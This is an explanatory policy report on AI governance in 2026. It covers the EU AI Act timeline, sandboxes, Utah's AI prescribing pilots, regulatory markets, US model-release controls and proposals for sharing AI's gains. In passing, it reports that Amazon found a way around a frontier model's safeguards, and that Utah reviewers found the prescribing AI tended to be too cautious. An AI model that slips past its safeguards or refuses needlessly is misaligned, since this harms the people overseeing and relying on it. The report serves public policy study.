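The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

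The delay was meant to give officials time to write the standards and guidelines that businesses need to comply, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This is a reasonable argument, since companies can't follow standards that haven't been written. But for another 16 months, lenders and employers may use stand-alone systems that have not met the new duties, although older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. The European Commission had first proposed letting the duties start earlier if the standards were ready. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they remove that chance of earlier protection.

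The Omnibus also affects how well anyone can test these systems. It gives developers more room to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. It also postpones the deadline for each member state to set up a regulatory sandbox for AI to 2 August 2027, the law firm VdA reports. If a country waits until then, companies will have only four months to use its sandbox before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

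Narayanan and Kapoor criticise such tiers. They argue that labelling a whole domain such as insurance, hiring or welfare benefits "high-risk" may be a category error, because risk can vary more between tasks within a domain than between domains. A benefits office might use one AI system to refuse claims and another to turn scanned forms into text. If both face the same duties, the office may give up the harmless one. The spread of AI will also create new tasks, which a list written today might put in the wrong tier.

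There is still a good case for labels. Officials can't examine every task in every office, and a list tells companies in advance what they must do. Without one, each company would judge its own risk and have an interest in judging it low. Labels also help people who can't easily defend themselves afterwards, such as a rejected job applicant who may never know that software made the decision. And a harmless-looking task can have serious results, for instance if the form-reading software drops a digit from someone's income and the office refuses the claim.

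The criticism applies only partly to the AI Act as written. The Act lists particular uses within each domain, and it exempts a system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. The form-reader would probably be exempt, but its developer would still have to document why. Small firms may find it safer to stay out of the market than to argue that their system is exempt. Officials will not know how much useful AI the Act deters until its duties apply.

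### Do sandboxes work?

A regulatory sandbox is a staged trial set up in law. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, set up the first in November 2015 to let companies test new products on a limited number of customers. The FCA selects applicants that offer consumers something new. Each company gets a case officer, tests its product for six months, submits a report and can then apply for permanent authorisation. More than 50 countries have since copied the idea.

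In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied the first five groups admitted to the sandbox, 118 companies out of 375 applicants. Because the groups entered at different times, they could compare companies already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. Entry raised the capital a company attracted over the next two years by 15%, or about $700,000, and its probability of attracting any by 50%. A comparison with similar companies that never entered gave nearly the same increase in capital. About 75% of the sandbox companies were still operating at the time of the study, compared with 60% of the similar companies outside it.

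The sandbox seems to have worked by reducing uncertainty. Small and young companies gained most, and much of the extra money came from foreign investors and from people who had not backed the company before. These investors know least about a company, so a regulator's supervision should reassure them most. Companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help with the rules. A second study, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022), found signs that the benefits spread beyond the participants.

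This is good evidence that sandboxes help companies, although the FCA chose the entrants and may have picked those that would have done well anyway. It does not show that sandboxes keep harmful products out, because a company can raise money and survive while selling a bad product. The sandbox might even help it do so if investors mistake admission for approval. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to measure the effect on consumers.

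### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has applied the idea to medicine. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for a particular product for a limited time. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, as the office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began a 12-month pilot in which a chatbot renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, for $4. The chatbot checks for side effects, allergies and interactions with other drugs, and passes complicated cases to a doctor. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. In the autumn a second company, Nolla Health, went further with an app that issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the app serves adults only,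 excludes severe acne and chooses among creams and other skin treatments that doctors approved beforehand.

In both pilots, doctors check less as the trial goes on:

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: acne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each renewal before it goes out, for the first 250 in each class of drug | A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out, for 100 patients |
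| 2 | A doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards | Doctors review prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Doctors check a random sample of about 10% | Doctors check a sample every week |

The figures for Doctronic's first and last stages come from the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The stages avoid a fault that Narayanan and Kapoor find in other rules. Those rules treat a decision as either fully automated or not, so companies have little reason to develop forms of oversight in between.

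Small trials catch common errors much better than rare ones. Suppose an AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 prescriptions. The chance of seeing no such mistake would be about 90% among the first 100 patients, about 78% among 250 renewals and about 61% among 500 patients. The later checks therefore matter as much as the early ones, particularly for drugs that can interact dangerously. Acne creams can do little harm, so weaker evidence is enough for them under the rule for weighing the two errors. The case for starting with acne creams is stronger than the case for moving quickly to other drugs.

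Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the first pilot, citing the danger of renewing medicines automatically. The board's head said members had learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), answering that medical specialists had reviewed the plan, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer for the first stage, when a doctor can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, but it does less to address the later stages, which worried the board most.

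The early results are encouraging but limited. In *Healthcare AI*, slides prepared for the board, State of Utah officials report that reviewing clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another, that the AI tended to be too cautious, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. The state removed one drug from the list and began an independent evaluation. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. However, agreement with clinicians is a weaker test than patients' health. Epic's tool also looked good when Epic judged it by what clinicians did.

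Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review. Doctronic regards its chatbot as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

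### Liability and legal certainty

Liability gives a company a reason to test its product before release, since it may have to pay for any harm the product causes. In principle this suits AI well, because the company usually knows more than any official about how likely its system is to fail, and a regulator doesn't have to predict every use.

Liability works badly if companies expect to pay for only part of the harm. The invented tool described earlier has a 70% chance of working, with a benefit of 100 if it works and a harm of 300 if it fails. The company might collect the whole benefit but expect courts to make it pay for only a third of any harm, because many victims would never sue. It would then compare an expected gain of 70 with an expected cost of 30 and release the tool, although the expected harm to everyone is 90.

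Courts also have to decide who pays when AI causes harm. A wrong prescription might be the fault of the company that trained the model, the company that built the app, or the doctor who checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is often unclear how liability law applies to AI, and they warn against holding model developers liable for every use, since developers can't foresee them all. Sandboxes can leave liability in place while relaxing other rules. In another Utah pilot for prescription renewals, the state suspended enforcement of its licensing rules but did not waive liability for harm to patients, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

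Uncertainty can also keep good products out of use, because a cautious hospital or insurer may refuse a tool if it is unclear who would be responsible for its mistakes. In such cases a new rule can speed up diffusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor give two American examples. The ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures and records legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear requirements for small drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly.

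Neither example shows how much of the growth the rule caused, since online shopping and drones might have spread quickly anyway. But the rules did settle whether courts would accept electronic signatures and what drone operators had to do to fly legally, and uncertainty about both had made people hesitate. The equivalent for AI prescribing in Utah would be for the FDA to say clearly whether such a system needs its approval.

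## What kind of body should oversee AI?

Utah's AI office and medical licensing agency oversee an AI prescribing app in the state, and the FDA may have authority over it too. Who should oversee general-purpose models is even less clear. A good overseer meets four criteria: it has the expertise to understand the product, acts fast enough to keep up with it, is independent of the companies it supervises, and is accountable to the public, so that people can find out what it decided, challenge the decision and replace those responsible.

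### Five designs

Governments can leave AI to the regulators that already supervise each sector. The FDA knows how a medical device can hurt a patient, and it has the legal power to keep a device off the market. But a general-purpose model that both a pharmacist and a hacker can use doesn't belong to any one sector.

A central AI agency would bring scarce specialists together. Amodei, for example, wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. But a central agency would have to cover many fields. When California considered a seven-member AI commission in 2026, the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for fields as different as health care and cybersecurity, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Chamber represents businesses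 that the commission would have affected. A commission can also hire staff, but they would have to learn about each sector, just as sector regulators have to learn about AI.

Several regulators with overlapping powers form what political scientists call polycentric governance. One regulator may catch what another misses, and a company can't escape scrutiny by winning over just one of them. The drawbacks are duplicated work and doubt about who is responsible. American states are building such a system without having planned it. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on large AI developers, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork".

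Government testing institutes examine models without regulating them. Since 2024, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested models before release with the companies' consent. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says companies could extend this arrangement without any new law. An institute like this can build expertise, but it can't stop a release, and a company can withdraw its cooperation.

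Finally, a government can license private firms to supervise AI. The table shows rough tendencies, since much depends on the details of each law.

| Design | Expertise | Speed | Independence from industry | Accountability to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators | Strong on the sector, often weak on AI | Fast where they already have powers | Mixed, after long dealings with the same firms | Strong, through published rules and courts |
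| Central agency | Strong on AI, thin on each sector | Slow to set up, then fast | At risk, as lobbyists have one target | Strong, as one body takes the blame |
| Overlapping regulators | Broad | Slow to agree, though one can act alone | Strong, as a firm must win over several | Weak where responsibility is unclear |
| Testing institutes | Strong on models | Fast | Weak if access needs the firm's consent | Weak if results stay secret |
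| Licensed private regulators | Strong if they can pay for talent | Fast | Weak, as firms choose and pay them | Indirect, through the licence |

Governments can combine these designs. For example, a testing institute could advise sector regulators that hold the legal powers, so the FDA and a banking regulator would not each need a full team of AI specialists.

### Regulatory markets, step by step

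The most developed proposal for private regulators comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that such regulators would supervise. They first set it out in 2019, and a new version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), argues that today's rules have two faults.

The first fault is technical. Laws require AI to be unbiased or open to human oversight without saying how to measure either. Governments hope that standards bodies will fill in the details, but under the main international standard for managing AI, each business sets its own objectives and assesses itself against them. The second fault concerns democracy. Most members of the committees that write such standards work for the companies that will use them. This did little harm in standards for screw threads, but AI standards involve deciding what counts as discrimination, which is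 a political question.

A state can write precise technical tests for AI quickly, as China has done. A standards body there turned general rules for chatbots into numerical tests within about a year. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. However, Hadfield and Clark note that nobody knows how the tests affect the quality of the models.

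Their own proposal works in four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make a biological weapon.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. In the weapons case, a government panel of experts would judge firms that attack models to find their weaknesses.
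3. Every company that builds or uses the AI in question must hire a licensed regulator, and it may switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and convenience. They are not supposed to compete on strictness, because the government has fixed the outcome.
4. The government checks the results and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark hope that competition between regulators will draw investors and engineers into inventing better ways to test AI. They also think it would help companies that sell in many countries. One regulator of facial recognition might inspect the training data, while another might test the finished system on different groups of people. Governments would not have to agree on a single standard, because each would license the regulators whose methods it trusted, and a company could choose one licensed everywhere it wanted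 to sell.

### What would make private regulators lax

A company that must hire a regulator has reason to pick the one that causes it the least trouble. If the government can't see the results, the easiest way for a regulator to be cheap and convenient is to check less.

Hadfield and Clark warn against repeating two past failures of oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave risky investments high ratings. The law protected the agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally supervised them. Before two 737 MAX airliners crashed, the FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check the work properly.

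Competition between regulators also requires many customers, and only a few companies build the most capable AI models. A regulator with three clients might lose a third of its income by offending one of them. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for AI in hiring or banking, where there are thousands of companies, than for the frontier developers that worry people most.

How the government pays regulators also matters. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to compare two kinds of payment. A "bounty" rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

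A simplified version shows why the bounty fails. The government pays a bounty of 2. Thorough work costs a regulator 1 per company, while careless work is free but catches nobody. Companies behave safely only if they see that their regulator is thorough.

| Regulator's profit per company | Thorough | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |

The bounty pays regulators for reporting violations. A thorough regulator deters violations, so it has none to report and earns no bounty. Regulators therefore do better by being careless, and companies become unsafe. The vigilant payment instead rewards regulators for deterring violations.

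The scheme works only if the government finds out what the regulators missed, so officials still need people who can inspect AI themselves. Bova and colleagues also warn that generous payments can hold back companies whose products carry little risk. Their results come from a model, not a real market, but they show that a plausible incentive can have the opposite of its intended effect.

### What became of California's SB 813

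California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a bolder version of this idea. The state's attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court, except against a claim of intentional misconduct.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) pointed out several weaknesses in the bill. The certifiers would have audited their own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Business groups and lawyers for injured consumers both opposed the bill. The legal shield that came with certification would also have given certifiers more reason to be lax, because developers would have wanted the certificate more than the scrutiny.

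CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators weakened the bill in stages. They first reduced the shield to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then replaced that presumption with a plan for a state commission, and later dropped the commission too. Governor Newsom signed what was left on 9 September 2026.

According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the final text gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. A court may consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to accept it as proof of safety. California has kept the licensing step of a regulatory market but left out the requirement that companies hire a verifier. Careless developers can therefore skip assessment, though careful ones may pay for it to impress customers.

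Illinois did nearly the reverse. From 2028, its new law will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). But the auditors will check whether a company follows its own published safety standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a company that promises little will find the audit easier to pass.

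A draft federal law from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to hire a CAISI-licensed verifier to audit them twice a year. However, the draft also protects verifiers from liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hadfield and Clark identify such protection as one of the conditions behind the rating agencies' failure.

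### The United States in 2026

While legislators debated audits, the executive branch began deciding when companies could release their models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

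The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a site on law and security policy, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without relying on an existing law or a new one from Congress.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing export control law to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. They stayed offline until 1 July.

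Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called Washington's decision "entirely arbitrary". The decision apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards, without a formal test or an agreed threshold for danger. Export law was also not designed for such decisions.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and in July it got approval for a wider launch. By early August officials had reportedly finished the voluntary framework, but they kept it secret. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework left out open models, which anyone can download, although Chinese developers were releasing advanced ones.

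Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licence, though none does alone. His follow-up in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026), noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

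Discretion let officials act within days, when a new law might have taken years, and the danger may have been real. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But without written criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to a danger or punishing a company they disliked. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label it a "supply chain risk".

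Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no way of knowing. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework.

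Officials have good reason to keep some details secret, since a published test of hacking ability could teach people to hack or help developers train a model to pass it. That reason does not apply to the basic procedure, such as which models need review, who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal.

The greatest harm was to legal certainty. A hospital or software firm that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model without warning for 19 days, and might hesitate to depend on a frontier model again. Companies can find a known rule easier to work under than a lighter one that might change suddenly. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some people in the industry were longing for a return to Biden-style regulation.

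Some critics of the arrangement want stronger oversight. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the June order had a sound structure but should have been mandatory. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. The James Madison Institute warns instead that any official checkpoint, however well meant, will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Court review would reduce that danger, though a company might still obey an unlawful request to avoid a long legal fight.

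### How regulatory capture works

Companies can capture their regulators without bribing anyone. A rule change might earn one company $50 million and cost each of 100 million people a dollar, leaving the country $50 million worse off overall. The company could sensibly spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists to get the change, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon fighting it to save a dollar. Officials would hear mostly from the company and might sincerely come to agree with it.

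Hadfield and Clark list other routes to regulatory capture, including campaign donations, shared professional networks and regulators' dependence on companies for information. That dependence is severe in AI because few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked for the developers. The founder of METR, a leading independent testing group, and the first head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor both used to work at OpenAI. Their careers show how few experts a regulator can choose from, though they are not evidence of capture.

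| Route to capture | Feature that reduces it |
|---|---|
| Companies control the information | Inspectors have a legal right to see models and records |
| The company pays its overseer | The fee doesn't depend on the result, or comes from a shared fund |
| Officials hope for jobs in the industry | They must wait before joining a company they supervised |
| One office makes the decision | Several bodies have powers, or share the appointments |
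| Nobody outside sees the reasons | Officials publish them, and evaluators may publish their criticisms |

Some of these features have supporters in the industry. According to the Assembly Committee's analysis, Anthropic has proposed funding evaluators with government money or a shared fund, and wants them to be largely free to publish their findings. But each feature has a drawback. A long waiting period, for example, may put off the experts an agency most needs, since their skills go out of date quickly.

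### Can the state do the job?

Every design depends on state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Even a regulatory market needs officials who can judge the private regulators. Hadfield and Clark think supervising five or ten such regulators would be easier than supervising 1,000 AI companies, but they accept that the government would still need money and technical staff.

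Adding procedures is a common way to keep officials honest, but it can leave them unable to act. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued that American lawyers put too much faith in procedural rules, such as long consultations and court challenges over how an agency reached its decision. These rules are meant to make agencies legitimate and protect them from capture, but Bagley thinks they often do the opposite, because they use up an agency's time and well-funded companies are best at exploiting them.

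The events of 2026 show what can happen with too little procedure, so Bagley's argument is best read as a reason to choose procedures carefully. Publishing criteria and giving reasons takes officials little time, but procedures that let every affected company delay a decision can hold it up for years.

Governments also need this capacity when they use AI themselves. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners follow the city's rules. The following March, reporters at The Markup found that it was telling people they could do illegal things, such as taking a share of workers' tips or turning away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The law on both points was clear, so city lawyers could probably have found the errors by asking the chatbot ordinary questions for an afternoon.

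Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that an independent body assess an AI system before a government uses it. The assessors would ask whether the expected benefit relies on technology that doesn't exist yet, whether the agency can monitor the system, and whether a solution without AI would do the job with less risk. For the New York chatbot, they might have concluded that a better search page would do. A full assessment of every minor tool would create the kind of burden that Bagley describes, so full assessments make more sense for systems that affect people's rights or income. Staff who can assess AI systems can also help a city buy useful ones with more confidence.

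### Companies that promise to serve the public

Some AI companies have tried to build oversight into their own structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. This legal form requires directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, but members of the public can't sue if the directors get the balance wrong.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elect a majority of its board, so they can replace directors who neglect its mission. They do not run the company or approve its models. The trustees choose their own successors, and no voter or public official can remove them. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

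The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's directors and can dismiss them. After a reorganisation in October 2025, it also held about 26% of the company's shares, and its safety committee could halt the release of a model. But nearly all the foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board as well, so they were largely supervising themselves.

An earlier crisis had shown how weak such control can be. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff and investors.

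Outside officials can strengthen a company's promises. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, before it could reorganise in 2025. They obtained a commitment that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. Unlike the trustees and directors, these officials answer to voters and can go to court.

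## How could the gains from AI be shared widely?

A regulator can make AI safe to use without changing who earns money from it. When a bank or factory produces more with AI, the gains might go to staff as higher pay, to customers as lower prices or to shareholders as profit. Growth alone does not determine how those gains are divided, and in the best-known historical case wages trailed far behind output for decades.

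### The wage lag of the Industrial Revolution

The economist David Ricardo first thought that machinery would help workers, then changed his mind, probably because of what it did in the textile trade. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) use this case in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* to ask what AI might do to wages. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, yet cotton weavers' real wages (adjusted for prices) did not rise for decades. Automation also pushed workers into unhealthy factories, where they had little freedom and employers watched them closely.

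Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation reduces the need for people to do the tasks it takes over. Wages can still rise, but only if the technology creates new tasks in which people are productive or if related industries hire enough extra staff. Even then, workers are unlikely to gain much unless they have the power to demand a share.

The economic historian Robert Allen found a similar lag in national figures and named it after Friedrich Engels, who described it in 1844. *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, cites his finding that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that the rate of profit doubled and profits took a growing share of national income. After the middle of the 19th century, wages grew in line with productivity.

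Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because workers mostly buy things other than what they make. Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth a week and is paid the price of 5. New machines raise output to 14 yards and pay to the price of 7, so the weaver still gets half. If cloth has meanwhile become 20% cheaper relative to bread, the weaver's pay buys only as much bread as the price of 5.6 yards did before. The weaver now makes 40% more cloth but can buy only 12% more bread.

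If Crafts is right, cheaper food would have helped the weavers more than a tax on profits. Workers could face a similar problem with AI if it makes software and entertainment cheap while rent and childcare keep getting more expensive. Crafts also thinks technology improved only modestly in this period, and says it is not an example of rapid automation badly cutting labour's share of income.

Scholars also disagree about what ended the lag in wages. *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* (Riso, 2026) credits labour laws, public education and social insurance. Allen gives more weight to investment: high profits paid for machinery and buildings, and wages caught up once there was enough capital. Some of the dates fit Allen's account better. England did not make schooling compulsory until 1880, and Britain had no national insurance until 1911, so neither explains why wages began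 to catch up decades earlier. Laws on factory hours came sooner and may have helped. This history is good evidence that most people can wait two generations to benefit much from growth, but weaker evidence that new institutions end the wait.

### Who would pay, and when

Proposals for sharing AI's gains differ most in who pays and how soon anyone would benefit. A dividend only distributes money, so another mechanism has to raise it.

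| Mechanism | Who pays | When people would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on profits or capital | Owners of capital, and partly workers if firms invest less | Within a year or two of a new law, if there are profits to tax |
| Public stakes in AI firms | Existing shareholders, whose holdings shrink | When the firms pay dividends or the public fund sells shares |
| Dividend to every resident | Taxpayers, or the owners who gave up shares | Soon after the money is available |
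| Windfall clause | Shareholders of the firms that sign | Only if profits become enormous |
| Bargaining rights | Employers, and customers if prices rise | At the next round of pay talks |
| Public computing power | Taxpayers | After a few years of building and research |

### Taxes on profits and capital

In the United States, the tax system would capture little of an AI boom that mainly enriched investors. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work through four scenarios for the next 30 years, without saying how likely each is. In the most extreme, AI makes the economy 35% larger than it would otherwise be, but all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. In that scenario, 6% of workers lose their jobs permanently, and the rest earn no more than they would have without AI.

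The government gets little of the extra income because it taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues put the tax on ordinary returns from new investment at about 10%. Unusually high profits are taxed at about 28%, because the company pays 21% and investors then pay about 9% of what remains. After combining the two rates and allowing for evasion, they assume that AI income would be taxed at 15%, compared with the average of 25.9% that the richest fifth pay on their income overall.

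Over 30 years, the boom would cut federal debt by 49% of GDP at the lower tax rate. If the same people received the same income partly as pay, and so paid 25.9% tax on it, debt would fall by 94% of GDP.

The simplest remedy is to raise existing taxes on corporate profits and capital gains (profits from selling assets). The government could also end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. Some AI companies are open to higher taxes. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests raising taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the wealthiest, and possibly taxing automated labour. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could finance a basic income.

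Others would tax AI directly. According to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment*, Anthropic's list of possible revenue sources includes levies on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Such a levy would raise money even from companies that make no profit, but it would also make AI more expensive for hospitals and schools, and so slow the adoption that produces its benefits. A tax on profits avoids most of this problem because a company owes nothing until it makes a profit.

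### Public stakes in AI companies

A government that owns shares in AI companies benefits when they grow, without waiting for them to report taxable profits. By June 2026, President Trump had told reporters that companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching a similar plan to officials since early 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI*, reports industry estimates that a voluntary stake would be between 1% and 5%. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the White House had published no details by July.

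Senator Sanders's bill would instead make companies hand over half their stock to a government fund. It covers any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), and companies would also have to give the government half of any shares they issued later. Firms such as Google would have to split off their AI business, and the public would own half of it. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and vote its shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

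In 2021, Altman proposed that large companies contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and that every adult receive some of the proceeds in cash and stock (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*). After ten years, the public would have received a little over a fifth of each company.

Dynan and colleagues give three reasons to prefer public shareholdings to taxes. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax, but selling off a public fund is harder. People may also see income from shares as something they own and taxes as something the government takes. Finally, companies work hard to shrink their taxable profits in order to enrich shareholders, and a public shareholder would gain from that too.

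The main drawback of government stakes in AI companies is a conflict of interest. Officials had just spent June deciding when OpenAI and Anthropic could release their models, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in those decisions. Kimball's *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) argues that a government with half the shares would have reason never to let the companies fail. The companies may want the government as a shareholder. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that they are seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

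A fund that owned shares but could not vote them would reduce the danger, though officials would still want the share price to rise. Sanders instead wants a fund that uses its votes to block harmful decisions and gives Americans "the ability to slow it down". But slower development would probably lower the value of the shares and therefore everyone's dividend. People who depended on AI companies for income might become less willing to restrain them.

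David Sacks raises a different concern, reported by Bao Yilong (2026) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He warns that public ownership would merge the state with the companies and could lead to pervasive surveillance of citizens. This danger is greatest if the government gains control over how the companies use their data, and a fund without voting rights would not have that control.

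### A dividend for every resident

A national dividend sounds larger in total than it does per person. If AI brought the US government $100 billion a year and it divided the money equally among 340 million people, each would get about $294. The same arithmetic gives very different results for the current proposals:

| Source of the money | Total per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year from a fund that owns 5% of OpenAI, at a company value of $850 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
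| $100 billion in tax | $100 billion | $294 |
| 5% a year from Sanders's fund, at an estimated value of $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| A basic income of $15,000 | $5.1 trillion | $15,000 |

The $7 trillion estimate comes from *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office. It depends on share prices, so if they halved, the payment would fall to about $515. A fund that owned half the stock would lose as much as all the other shareholders combined, although the office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear such losses. Fast-growing companies also tend to pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares every year to raise the cash.

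A basic income pays everyone enough, or nearly enough, to live on, whether or not they work. A basic income of $15,000 would be slightly below the poverty line for a single person, yet Dynan and colleagues calculate that it would cost nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and debt interest. If it replaced existing benefits, money would move from poor, elderly and disabled people to others who need it less. Campaigners think the cost is worthwhile. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than 1,000 signatories, calls a basic income a "dividend" on the writing, art and research that companies used to train AI. Its signatories also promise to give part of their own earnings from AI to the cause.

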